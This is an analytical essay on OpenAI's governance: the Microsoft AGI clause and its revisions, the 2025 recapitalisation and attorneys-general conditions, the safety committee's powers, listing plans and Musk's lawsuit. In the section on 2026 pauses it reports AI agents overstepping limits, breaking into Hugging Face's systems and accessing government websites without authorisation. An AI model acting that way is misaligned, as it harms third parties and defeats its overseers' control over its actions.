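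Nadella may have overstated his position, since he was trying to reassure customers. *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance* (Ticong, 2025) reports that the contract barred Microsoft from using OpenAI's research to develop AGI on its own. If that ban already applied in 2023, Microsoft could have kept its products going, but a new laboratory under Altman with the same goal as OpenAI would have given OpenAI's board grounds to sue. This was never tested, because Altman returned to OpenAI.

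Microsoft's position also let Nadella give his views on who should join the new board. He testified that he had objected to two candidates, the former Google Cloud chief Diane Greene and the investor Bing Gordon, because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. He had also suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation, whom OpenAI later appointed. He said Altman and other insiders had asked for his views, and that the board could have ignored his advice. California Insider quotes him as saying of his suggestions, "I didn't think the challenge was safety."

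### The clause that excluded AGI

The licence had an exception for AGI from the beginning. OpenAI's 2019 announcement offered Microsoft only "some of our pre-AGI technologies" (Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*). The 36-page contract from that year, which became public during Musk's trial, defined AGI in almost the same words as OpenAI's charter, according to *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed*.

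The exception let OpenAI raise money on the products it made before AGI while reserving AGI for the nonprofit's mission. Willison quotes a 2023 scenario by the columnist Matt Levine in which OpenAI builds a superintelligence, the nonprofit's board sends the investors a cheque for their capped return, and the investors have no legal recourse.

OpenAI's board alone could declare that AGI had arrived, without Microsoft's consent or an outside opinion. If it did, Microsoft could keep using the models it already had but risked losing access to later ones. On paper, this gave the nonprofit power over its largest investor.

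The charter's test, whether a system outperforms humans at "most economically valuable work", would have been hard to apply in a dispute, because people could disagree about which work counts, how much of it is "most", and which humans to compare the system with. In December 2024 the news site The Information reported that an unpublished 2023 agreement used a financial test instead. Under that agreement, OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when it had systems able to generate the maximum total profits its earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled to. That maximum was about $100 billion, according to documents OpenAI had given investors.

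That figure is close to the $92 billion in Microsoft's memo, so the test was probably meant to keep the licence in force until OpenAI could pay its early investors in full. This makes some sense as a bargain, since the profit cap entitled them to nothing more. But the test is a much weaker safeguard than the charter's definition. A system could outperform most scientists, or be very dangerous, well before it could earn $100 billion, and Microsoft would keep its rights to that system until then.

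The financial test may not have limited the board in this way. Ticong describes the profit threshold as an alternative to a declaration by the board, so either could have cut Microsoft off. In The Information's account, the threshold was a condition OpenAI had to meet. The board would have had much more power under Ticong's reading, but the 2023 wording would be needed to tell which account is correct.

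### The October 2025 agreement

Microsoft and OpenAI signed a non-binding memorandum in September 2025 (Microsoft, 2025) and a definitive agreement on 28 October. Microsoft also supported OpenAI's recapitalisation. OpenAI (2025) published a summary of the new terms.

OpenAI would still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts now had to verify the declaration. The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* noted that the companies did not disclose who would sit on the panel or what criteria it would use. Under the published terms, the panel could only review a declaration that OpenAI had already made. If OpenAI built AGI but did not declare it, neither Microsoft nor the public had a stated way to convene the panel.

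OpenAI had a strong reason to declare AGI, though, because its obligation to share revenue with Microsoft would end once AGI was verified. Microsoft had reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI prematurely (Fortune, 2025), and the panel protected Microsoft against that.

Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products now ran through 2032 and included models developed after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails", which OpenAI did not define. This reversed the central point of the original clause, which had excluded those models. AGI would now end only the exclusivity of Microsoft's rights and Azure's exclusivity over the API, the interface through which other companies' software uses the models.

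Microsoft's rights to research would end sooner, when the panel verified AGI or after 2030, whichever came first. "Research" meant the confidential methods OpenAI used to develop its models and systems, as well as models intended only for internal use or research.

OpenAI then listed what research did not include: model architecture, weights, inference code (which runs a trained model), fine-tuning code (which adapts one), and intellectual property in data-centre hardware and software. These exclusions favour Microsoft because they take the items out of the category that expires early. OpenAI wrote in its summary that Microsoft "retains these non-Research IP rights". *Expert panel will determine AGI arrival in new Microsoft-OpenAI agreement* wrongly says that the rights to weights and architecture end when AGI is verified or in 2030.

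Lockwood, in notes on the agreement, finds the original text unclear about the line between research and non-research property. OpenAI also gave no separate end date for the excluded items. Microsoft's rights to them probably last through 2032, like its rights to the models, since a licence to a model is of little use without its weights.

If OpenAI kept a model for internal use, the model counted as research, and Microsoft's rights to it would lapse by the end of 2030 at the latest. Until then, Microsoft apparently had rights even to a model that OpenAI had decided not to release. It is unclear from the summary whether Microsoft could have sold such a model to customers, or whether a model that OpenAI built for sale and then withdrew would count as internal.

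Microsoft also became free to pursue AGI alone or with other partners. If it used OpenAI's technology for this before OpenAI declared AGI, its models would be subject to thresholds on computing power, which Ticong reads as upper limits. OpenAI described the thresholds as significantly larger than the systems used to train the leading models of the time, so they were no immediate obstacle. *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* (Sweezy, 2026) reports that Microsoft was building its own frontier models by June 2026.

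Under its 2025 agreement with Microsoft, OpenAI gained permission to release open-weight models "that meet requisite capability criteria". The charity's founding certificate had said that it would seek to open-source its technology when applicable, but the agreement set conditions on doing so. OpenAI had already published two open-weight models, gpt-oss, in August 2025, so the new term may have confirmed an existing understanding. The criteria are not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether they prevent OpenAI from publishing its strongest models.

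The agreement also let OpenAI develop some products with other companies, provided that any API products stayed on Azure, and offer its API to US national security customers on any cloud. Microsoft's licence did not cover OpenAI's consumer hardware. OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services, and Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing power.

### The end of exclusivity in April 2026

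On 27 February 2026 OpenAI announced new funding and a partnership with Amazon, whose cloud business competes with Microsoft's Azure. In a joint statement the same day, OpenAI and Microsoft said that Microsoft's exclusive licence continued and that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining it had not changed (OpenAI, 2026). They also said Azure would remain the only host for "stateless" API calls, in which the system keeps no record of earlier requests.

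This arrangement lasted two months. Microsoft was concerned that OpenAI's plan to sell products through Amazon's cloud would breach the contract, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*, and it was reportedly considering legal action. On 27 April the companies announced an amended agreement. Microsoft set out the main terms:

- Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive.
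- OpenAI can sell all its products on any cloud. They will normally appear on Azure first.
- Microsoft stops paying OpenAI a share of its revenue.
- OpenAI keeps paying Microsoft the same percentage through 2030, up to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress".

The Information reported that the cap is $38 billion, according to GeekWire. At a rate of 20%, OpenAI would reach it after $190 billion in sales.

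The announcement does not mention AGI. Willison infers from the phrase about technology progress that the AGI clause is dead, and The Decoder also reports that it is gone. A Financial Times report, republished by The Irish Times as *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026), is better evidence. It states that the companies scrapped the clause and quotes a person familiar with Microsoft's position: "We gave up exclusivity in return for certainty." This person said Microsoft would have OpenAI's models and a guaranteed revenue share without having to fear that OpenAI would trigger the clause. The contract is not public, but the clause very probably no longer threatens Microsoft's licence and income.

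It is less clear what has happened to the related terms. OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had set up a process to stop transferring "frontier research IP" to Microsoft, except what Microsoft needs to commercialise the models. Neither company has explained how long this will take, whether Microsoft can still use research it has already received, or whether the expert panel still has a role. Nor have they said whether the computing thresholds and the safety guardrails on models developed after AGI still apply. The Irish Times also reports that Microsoft will keep a non-exclusive licence after 2032, but the official announcement, which is the safer source, promises one only through 2032.

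### If OpenAI declared AGI in 2028

Suppose OpenAI is selling one model in 2028 when it finishes a much more capable one and declares it AGI. The table shows what Microsoft would keep under each set of terms. It assumes that the original licence would still have been in force in 2028 and that, under the second set of terms, the panel verifies the declaration.

| | Original terms, as reported | October 2025 terms | April 2026 terms |
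|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides that it is AGI | OpenAI's board, possibly subject to the profit test | OpenAI, then the expert panel | No published term depends on AGI |
| The older model | Microsoft keeps it | Microsoft keeps it through 2032, no longer exclusively | Microsoft keeps it through 2032, not exclusively |
| The new model | Microsoft has no right to it | Microsoft may use it through 2032, not exclusively and with safety guardrails | Microsoft may use it through 2032, not exclusively |
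| Research methods | Microsoft probably loses access to new ones | Microsoft's rights end | OpenAI was already winding down transfers |
| Revenue share paid to Microsoft | Unclear | Ends, though OpenAI pays what it owes over a longer period | Continues through 2030 or until the cap |

Under the October 2025 terms, if the panel rejected the declaration, Microsoft would keep its exclusivity and revenue share, and its research rights would run through 2030.

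If OpenAI had sales of $100 billion in 2029, a 20% share would be $20 billion. OpenAI would owe Microsoft none of that under the October 2025 terms if AGI had already been verified, but it would owe all of it under the April 2026 terms unless its payments had reached the cap.

Suppose OpenAI's board considers the new model too dangerous to release. Under the original terms, declaring that the model was AGI would have kept it from Microsoft. Under the October 2025 terms, a declaration would do so only if the model counted as internal and the panel agreed that it was AGI. If an internal model was dangerous but fell short of AGI, Microsoft would have kept its research rights to the model until the end of 2030.

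The April 2026 terms might help the board even without an AGI clause. If "research" still includes internal models, OpenAI would no longer give Microsoft the weights of those models, so Microsoft could not run them. But the licence still covers "models", and Microsoft could argue that this includes a finished model that OpenAI is holding back. Nothing in the published terms lets OpenAI suspend the licence on safety grounds. Once Microsoft has a copy of a released model, OpenAI may be unable to make it stop selling that model if someone later discovers a serious danger.

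### Protection or bargaining power

The original clause let the nonprofit refuse a profitable course. Its directors could have denied Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, the most valuable technology OpenAI would make, and Microsoft had agreed to this in advance. Under the 2019 definition, at least, Microsoft would have had few grounds to sue unless it could show that the declaration was false or made in bad faith.

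But the clause covered only Microsoft's access. It did not oblige OpenAI to use AGI for the public's benefit or to keep it off the market. After a declaration, OpenAI could have sold the same system through another cloud company. The clause also did not apply to dangerous models that fell short of AGI.

Using the clause would also have been risky, because OpenAI depended on Microsoft. In March 2026, OpenAI told prospective investors that Microsoft provided "a substantial portion of our financing and compute", according to Zawya. If the board had cut Microsoft off, OpenAI might have had an AGI but too few computers to run it. Microsoft depended on OpenAI too, which made the clause useful in negotiations. In *OpenAI撑起微软七成AI收入，合作背后竞争升温*, 陆 (2026) calculated from Microsoft's annual filing that the company earned $24.1 billion from its commercial agreements with OpenAI in the year to June 2026,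 perhaps 70% of its AI revenue.

OpenAI never invoked the clause, but gave it up in stages while winning commercial concessions. In October 2025 it accepted the panel and extended Microsoft's rights to cover models developed after AGI, while Microsoft backed the recapitalisation and gave up some control over OpenAI's computing. In April 2026 Microsoft gave up exclusivity, allowing OpenAI to sell through Amazon. By then, leaders of both companies had played down the idea of AGI. The contract Altman signed in October 2025 depended on the concept, but he had called AGI "not a super useful term" that August, as The Decoder noted.

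The clause therefore seems to have served mainly as bargaining power. A nonprofit could have used that power to benefit the public, by threatening a declaration to make Microsoft accept a safety delay, or by trading the clause for a right to suspend the licence when a model proved dangerous. But the concessions that OpenAI is known to have won were commercial, apart from the undefined guardrails of October 2025.

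## OpenAI's 2025 recapitalisation and the conditions set by two attorneys general

In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan under which its nonprofit would lose control of the business. In the restructuring it completed in October 2025, the nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, instead kept the power to appoint the company's directors. It also exchanged its claim on profits above the investors' caps for about 26% of the company's shares. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, agreed not to object after OpenAI accepted conditions.

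### The first plan and the change of course

In September 2024 news broke that Altman planned to remove the nonprofit board's control and take billions of dollars in equity, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. He reportedly took no equity in the end. OpenAI set out its plan that December. A public benefit corporation would "run and control" the business, and the nonprofit would hire its own staff for charitable projects in health care, education and science. The nonprofit would own shares but have no more say than any other minority shareholder. In January 2025 the press valued the proposed stake at about $30 billion, which was 19% of the company at its last valuation of $157 billion and 9% at the $340 billion it was then seeking.

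OpenAI argued that it had to restructure to raise capital, and that a successful company would leave the nonprofit better funded. The open letter *Not For Private Gain*, published the following April, replied that the charity's legal purpose was to ensure that AGI benefits humanity, not to build it. The letter argued that control over how OpenAI developed AGI was central to that purpose, so giving it up would breach the directors' duty to the public. On this view, no payment could compensate the charity for losing control, because a larger endowment for hospitals and schools does nothing to make AGI safe. A separate group of nonprofits, foundations and labour leaders petitioned California's attorney general to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) accused them of "serious misconceptions".

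By the time OpenAI sent that response, it had dropped the first plan. On 5 May 2025 it announced that the nonprofit would keep control of the new company. Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, had been reviewing the plan since October 2024. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) credits the change to "engagement and prompting" by her and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. OpenAI may also have acted out of self-interest. In February the Financial Times had reported that it was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit as a defence against a hostile takeover by Musk, and such rights protect a company's leaders as well as its mission.

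Not For Private Gain argued in a second letter that nonprofit control was not enough, because the new company's directors would no longer have to put the mission first unless OpenAI wrote that duty into the certificate of incorporation. OpenAI eventually did so, but only for decisions about safety and security.

### Who votes and who owns

The deal closed on 28 October 2025. The business became OpenAI Group PBC, and the Foundation received Class N common stock, which gives it the sole power to appoint the company's directors. The Foundation keeps this power even if its economic stake shrinks, until its own board decides to give up the shares.

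The Foundation can also remove directors at any time, but Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) points out that the certificate lets shareholders remove a director by a two-thirds vote. Shareholders other than the Foundation cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If all shares count equally and the Foundation votes its 26% against, a removal takes about 90% of everyone else's votes. New share issues make removal easier by diluting the Foundation's stake. If it fell to 15%, about 78% of the other votes would be enough. Investors could therefore remove a director they found too cautious, but the Foundation would still choose the replacement.

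The Foundation's 26% stake was worth about $130 billion when the recapitalisation closed. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former employees and investors held the other 47%, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. All of them now hold ordinary stock, which rises in value with the company and has no profit cap.

### What the charity gave up and gained

Under the old terms, investors and employees collected profits until they reached their caps, and the nonprofit took everything after that. OpenAI never published the total of those caps. The columnist Matt Levine put it at about $272 billion. The true figure may have been much higher, since Microsoft's cap was reportedly due to keep growing and OpenAI kept raising money. The table therefore also shows a total of $1 trillion, chosen only for comparison. The table leaves out taxes, shares issued later and the direct stake of about 2%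 that the nonprofit reportedly held before the recapitalisation.

| Total paid to all owners over time | Nonprofit's part, old terms, caps of $272 billion | Nonprofit's part, old terms, caps of $1 trillion | Nonprofit's part, new terms (26%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | $0 | $0 | $52 billion |
| $500 billion | $228 billion | $0 | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | $728 billion | $0 | $260 billion |
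| $5 trillion | $4.73 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion, plus any gain from the warrant |

Compared with the lower caps, the new terms are better for the charity only if the company pays out less than about $368 billion in total. Compared with the higher caps, the limit is about $1.35 trillion. If payouts go far above those totals, the charity receives much less than it would have under the caps, which were designed for payouts that large.

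Suppose the company has a 90% chance of paying out $200 billion and a 10% chance of paying out $5 trillion. With the lower caps, the charity's old claim is worth $473 billion on average and its new one $177 billion, even though the charity is better off under the new terms if the payout is $200 billion.

The Foundation also holds a warrant, a right to buy more shares at a set price. It pays out only if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, which implies a company worth at least $5 trillion. OpenAI has not disclosed how many shares the warrant covers. If the set price is ten times the 2025 price, as OpenAI's explanation suggests, the Foundation gains only from growth beyond that. For example, if the warrant covered shares worth $25 billion in 2025 and the price rose twelvefold, the Foundation could buy $300 billion of stock for $250 billion, a gain of $50 billion.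 That is small compared with the difference of trillions of dollars between the old and new terms in the last row of the table.

In exchange, the charity gets money sooner. Taylor (2025), the chairman of OpenAI's board, writes in *Built to benefit everyone* that the charity now has "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives". He announces an initial $25 billion commitment to health research and to technical work on making society resilient to AI, but gives no timetable. If AGI is dangerous, money spent on defences before it arrives may well do more good than a larger sum afterwards.

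Critics thought the price was far too low. In *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz put the loss at more than $250 billion and plausibly more than $500 billion. He also argued that OpenAI could have offered uncapped shares to new investors without lifting the caps on money it had already raised. His argument is hard to rebut if the aim was only to raise new money, but OpenAI also wanted to change the contractual rights of existing investors, above all Microsoft, and uncapped shares were probably part of what they wanted in return.

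OpenAI's board approved the terms unanimously after taking independent financial advice. Delaware hired its own adviser, the investment bank Moelis, and California made its consent conditional on the deal being financially fair or reasonable to the nonprofit. But outsiders cannot check whether the price was fair without knowing the old caps on investors' returns and the terms of the warrant. The nonprofit clearly gave up most of what it would have received if OpenAI became extremely successful. Whether it was underpaid overall depends on how likely that success was and how much investors could have collected before the nonprofit received its share.

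### The conditions and their legal force

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out the state's terms in 28 clauses. Delaware attached largely the same terms to its statement of no objection. Some of the terms are in the company's certificate of incorporation, some are in contracts between the Foundation and the company, and the rest are promises to the attorneys general.

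The certificate requires the company's directors to consider only the mission when they decide safety and security issues. The PBC statute would otherwise have them weigh stockholders' returns and other interests too. If a new model could earn $3 billion in a year but would help amateurs break into hospital networks, the directors may not count the $3 billion. They may still vote to release the model if they believe humanity benefits from getting it quickly. The rule does not expressly cover commercial matters that affect the mission, such as lobbying, an omission that Not For Private Gain criticises.

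The certificate also protects the Foundation's control. The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its stated mission or governance guidelines, sell itself or its material assets, or issue more Class N shares. It also needs approval to create other shares that vote on directors, except for some Class B stock.

Two contracts between the Foundation and the company give the Foundation further powers. One gives its safety committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The other gives the Foundation free access to the company's research, intellectual property, models and staff, as far as it reasonably needs them for the mission. If they disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. The company cannot end this second contract without the Foundation's consent. The arrangements must preserve the value of the intellectual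 property, so the Foundation could study a model's weights but presumably could not publish them.

The promises to California include the following:

- The safety committee's chair sits on the Foundation's board but not on the company's. He may observe all company board and committee meetings and receives the papers that its directors receive.
- A second Foundation director leaves the company's board within a year, which meant by 28 October 2026.
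- Most of the company's directors are independent, in the judgement of the company's own board.
- The company reports publicly on its progress towards the mission every year, which is more than the PBC statute requires.
- Senior company staff are available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and members of a Foundation committee twice a year.
- OpenAI keeps its headquarters in California and continues to reduce risks to teenagers.

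These promises are binding. The memorandum ends only if both sides agree in writing, and a court in San Francisco settles disputes. But a judge could tell far more easily whether OpenAI had published a report than whether it had done enough for teenagers.

OpenAI also agreed to publish its 2018 charter of principles as a guide to how the company would carry out the mission. A lawyer in Jennings's office called this one of the key concessions, and Not For Private Gain welcomed it because the charter contains the "stop and assist" promise. But the coalition noted that the promise would bind the company only if it were in the certificate, and OpenAI had not put it there. OpenAI's new principles of April 2026 leave the promise out. OpenAI could say it complies as long as it keeps the old charter online, but it would then have two sets of principles and no clear rule about which governs.

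The Foundation must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a change to the company's mission or a reduction of its Class N rights. The period starts only when the notice is complete, and the attorney general may hire experts at the Foundation's expense. The attorney general cannot use the notice process to veto a change and would have to go to court to stop it. Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, has told the Financial Times that her office is "not shy to go into the courtroom". Under Delaware law she represents the nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity.

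### What the safety committee can do

OpenAI's board set up the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024. At first, Altman was a member and the committee only made recommendations to the full board (OpenAI, 2024). That September, it became an independent oversight committee chaired by the computer scientist Zico Kolter (OpenAI, *An update on our safety & security practices*, 2024).

Under the 2025 terms, the committee can require safety measures "up to and including halting the release of models", even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. Its other powers come from a board resolution of 15 September 2024, which was still unpublished when Not For Private Gain assessed the deal.

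It is unclear whether the company must ask the committee before each release. The "approval right" in the memorandum suggests that it must. But under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on dangerous capabilities, an internal group of leaders recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and the committee "provides oversight". Likewise, under the company's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers its duties under Californian and European law, the committee sees material changes "for oversight". If the committee only oversees other people's decisions, it might not see every release in time. It would have to notice a problem and then intervene, perhaps with little information beyond what executives give it. The directors who dismissed Altman in 2023 had complained that they lacked reliable information.

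The committee's membership is also weakly protected. The Foundation must notify California before it materially changes the committee's authority, but the memorandum does not require notice before it replaces members. A Foundation board that disliked a decision to halt a release could apparently appoint a more agreeable committee, as long as the new chair was not on the company's board.

### Is the Foundation's control real?

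Taylor calls the new structure the "strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry". It is strong compared with an ordinary public benefit corporation. Investors cannot choose the directors, however many shares they buy, and directors who delay a dangerous model can rely on a rule in the certificate if stockholders sue. Attorneys general, who normally have little to do with how for-profit companies treat their missions, can act if the Foundation's directors neglect their duty. Senator Chris Coons's office praised the deal in *Senator Coons statement on Delaware agreement with OpenAI* (2025) for keeping a nonprofit in control while letting the company compete. Although angry about the price, thezvi was "reasonably happy" with the control rights, which he thought could matter more than the money if they lasted.

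Not For Private Gain found the outcome "inherently contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission" but a substantial improvement on the first plan. The nonprofit managed the whole business before 2025, but its direct powers are now limited to appointing the directors and vetoing decisions about safety. It has also lost its claim to govern AGI, which OpenAI had once explicitly reserved for it. The coalition also worried that the warrant, which rewards the Foundation for tenfold growth within 15 years, gives it a reason to prefer speed when its committee is deciding whether to hold back a model.

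The coalition doubted the Foundation's control mainly because mostly the same people sat on both boards. At closing the Foundation had eight directors, including Altman, and all except Kolter were also on the company's board. The Foundation's board is therefore mostly reviewing its own members when it reviews the company's directors. The coalition argued that if these people are loyal mainly to the company, the power to appoint and dismiss directors is "effectively meaningless" for the mission and chiefly protects the directors against large shareholders such as Microsoft. Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. Public Citizen's earlier *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* argued that OpenAI had clearly functioned as a for-profit company since at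 least November 2023.

OpenAI defends the overlap as a way to "avoid fragmented governance", and this argument has some merit. Directors who sit on the company's board see its budgets and plans, while a separate charity board might learn about a dangerous model only when the company chose to tell it. But Kolter attends company meetings and sees the papers without owing any duty to the company's shareholders, which provides most of this benefit without the conflict of interest. OpenAI could have given most of the Foundation's directors the same role.

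A foundation with a minority of the shares can control a large company, as the Danish drug maker Novo Nordisk shows. The Novo Nordisk Foundation owns about 28% of the company but has about 77% of the votes. In October 2025 seven of the company's directors, including the chairman, announced that they would leave after failing to agree with the foundation on how much of the board to replace. The foundation's chairman then took over as chairman of the company. But the dispute was about reviving the company's business, so it does not show that a foundation will give up profit for the public's sake.

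Henry Hansmann and Steen Thomsen studied 113 Danish companies owned by foundations and found that the companies performed better financially when their foundations kept more distance from management. The study measured profits rather than public benefit, but it gives little support to OpenAI's case for putting the same people on the boards of both its foundation and its company. Defenders of OpenAI have also compared it with Patagonia and Change.org, but thezvi replied that a trust holds all of Patagonia's voting stock and a nonprofit owns nearly all the rest, while Change.org's nonprofit owns the whole company. Neither company has outside investors who hold nearly three-quarters of its stock, as OpenAI does.

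### The pauses and the shelved model of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In response, OpenAI paused research runs in which its leading models could execute code or use tools with internet access. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, its next model. It slowed Astra's development until it had stronger safeguards, as its Preparedness Framework required, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

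OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed further measures on 18 August. OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error stage of training, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy. It was also holding back its largest planned run. It reported "great cost and delays" to its research, and estimated that its new monitoring took up about 20% of the computing power used by the work it monitored.

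On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the critical level, and two days later it released the model as GPT-6 Astra. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the company limited the most advanced cyber features to a small group of testers. Later that month OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that agents had exceeded their instructions, including by accessing government websites without authorisation. On 28 September it confirmed that it was holding back a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which was more persistent at completing tasks but too prone to unauthorised behaviour.

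The published accounts reveal little about who made these decisions, and do not show whether the safety committee ordered, approved or even discussed them. OpenAI's post of 18 August uses "we" throughout and mentions neither the board nor the committee. Altman also used "we" when he announced the training pause on X, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Slows Down AI Training After Cybersecurity Concerns Over New Model* (2026). The Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) attributes the delay of GPT-6.1 Astra to concerns voiced by researchers and quotes Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, who said that it "didn't quite meet the bar". The article does not mention the committee either.

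Management most likely acted first, so the committee had nothing to overrule. The committee may also have pressed for the pauses in private. If its approval right works as the memorandum describes, it must at least have had the chance to stop the release of GPT-6 Astra but let it go ahead.

OpenAI turned down a profitable course more than once in 2026, but an ordinary company could have done the same. Its models had just attacked another business, and a second incident could have brought lawsuits and regulation, so even a board that cared only about profit had reasons to slow down. No investor is known to have tried to reverse the pauses. If the executives wanted to release a model and the committee refused, that would show that the Foundation's powers make a difference, but there is no public case of this.

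The committee would also need good technical advice to make such a refusal. Not For Private Gain had urged the Foundation to give it full-time staff and outside experts, because part-time directors could hardly judge the work of thousands of employees on their own. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had dissolved its Preparedness team, which assessed models for catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this and said that research leaders in each risk area reported to Jain. Either way, the experts work for the company rather than the committee.

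### Preparing for a stock-market listing

Ending the profit caps made it easier for OpenAI to sell shares to the public. On the day the deal closed, Altman said a listing was probably necessary to pay for more powerful models. On 8 June 2026 OpenAI announced that it had confidentially filed for a listing. It set no date, saying that some things it wanted to do were "likely easier as a private company" (Eadicicco and Duffy, 2026, *OpenAI files for IPO*).

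In August the chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told staff that OpenAI would list in 2027 or sooner (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*). In September Altman ruled out listing in 2026, citing work on safety and alignment and calling it an "ill-advised moment" to go public (Stan, 2026, *Sam Altman rules out an OpenAI listing in 2026*). In November Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president, said the company would be ready in 2027.

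Altman's delay is weaker evidence of restraint than the pauses, because OpenAI could raise money privately in the meantime. It had raised $122 billion in March at an $852 billion valuation. By November it was seeking about $30 billion more at a valuation of over $1.4 trillion, partly in case the listing was delayed, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*.

Each funding round dilutes the Foundation's stake. In March the stake fell from 26% to about 22%, although its value rose to roughly $190 billion, assuming that the $852 billion valuation included the new money, the Foundation bought none of the new shares and OpenAI issued no others. A listing would dilute the stake further but would not affect the Foundation's power to appoint directors. The memorandum does not require 21 days' notice of a listing that leaves the Class N rights intact.

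A listing would also require OpenAI to publish a prospectus, which should describe the Foundation's rights and might reveal the terms of the warrant. If OpenAI delayed a model, the directors would see the share price react within minutes. More investors could sue over how the directors balance profit and mission, because the stake required to sue would fall from 2% of the stock, worth about $17 billion at the March valuation, to $2 million.

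## Musk v. OpenAI: who can enforce a charitable purpose

The attorneys general of Delaware and California can sue OpenAI to enforce its charitable purpose. Elon Musk tried to do so as a donor. In 2024 he sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman, accusing them of turning the charity he had helped to fund into a business, and he later added Microsoft as a defendant for helping them. In May 2026 a jury found that he had sued too late. The judge agreed and dismissed his claims, so the court never decided whether OpenAI had violated its mission.

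Musk's federal lawsuit began with 26 claims. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed many of them early and postponed others, including antitrust claims, to a second phase. Days before the trial, Musk dropped his fraud claims (Mekelburg and Burnson, 2026, *Musk drops fraud claims against OpenAI, Altman ahead of trial*). That left claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment against OpenAI and its two leaders, and a claim that Microsoft had knowingly assisted the breach.

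### Did Musk's gifts create a trust?

Under California law, a charitable trust needs a person who intends to create it (the settlor), property and a charitable purpose. Musk argued that his donations met this test because he had made them on the condition that OpenAI would be open source and remain a nonprofit.

In a motion asking the judge to decide the case without a trial, OpenAI (2025) replied that Musk had made ordinary gifts for a charity's general purposes, which do not create a trust the donor can enforce. It said that its tax returns and audited accounts listed no restricted donations, and that Musk had seen no reason to object to them. The conditions his lawyers cited came from OpenAI's own certificate and charter, which govern every donor's money. Musk had also given four Teslas, but they went to the employees he had chosen. OpenAI argued that his time, advice and reputation could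 not form a trust either, because they were not property.

Gonzalez Rogers refused OpenAI's motion on 15 January 2026. In her ruling, published as FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, she reasoned that a gift can create a trust even if the donor's condition matches what the charity already does, as with a gift to a research hospital "to support medical research". She left it for the trial to decide whether Musk had attached his two conditions. She had also left that question open in March 2025, when she declined to block an early version of the restructuring. Fortune (2025) quotes her as saying that if the donations had created a trust, "the balance of equities would certainly tip toward plaintiffs". Critics of OpenAI found this encouraging, although she had not found that a trust existed.

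Reports differ on how much Musk gave. The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit* puts it at about $44 million between 2015 and 2017, and Fortune at about $45 million. The court's figure is about $38 million, based on exhibits in the case, and neither side disputed it. It includes $12.7 million for office rent, which Musk paid until September 2020. The remaining $25 million or so matches five of the $5 million quarterly payments he made in 2016 and 2017. The court's figure is more reliable because neither article itemises its own. Depending on the figure used, Musk supplied 28% to 34% of the $133.2 million that OpenAI received in donations from 2016 to 2020.

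### The alleged breach and the people who gained

Musk's lawyers argued that OpenAI had stripped the charity of its resources. OpenAI moved all its employees, and "substantially all" of the intellectual property the nonprofit had developed, into the for-profit partnership it had set up in 2019. An OpenAI witness testified that investors' profit caps came to "north of $250 billion", all of it payable before the nonprofit's share. Steven Molo, Musk's lead trial lawyer, compared the result to a museum shop that takes over the museum and sells the Picassos, according to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026).

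OpenAI denied promising to remain a nonprofit forever. It said it was still a mission-driven nonprofit and had needed investors to compete with Google DeepMind. It also argued that Musk had wanted a for-profit himself, provided he controlled it. He had sought a majority of the equity in 2017 talks, and he later proposed that OpenAI "attach to Tesla as its cash cow". Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director who had also worked for Musk, did not back up his account of the founding commitments in her testimony.

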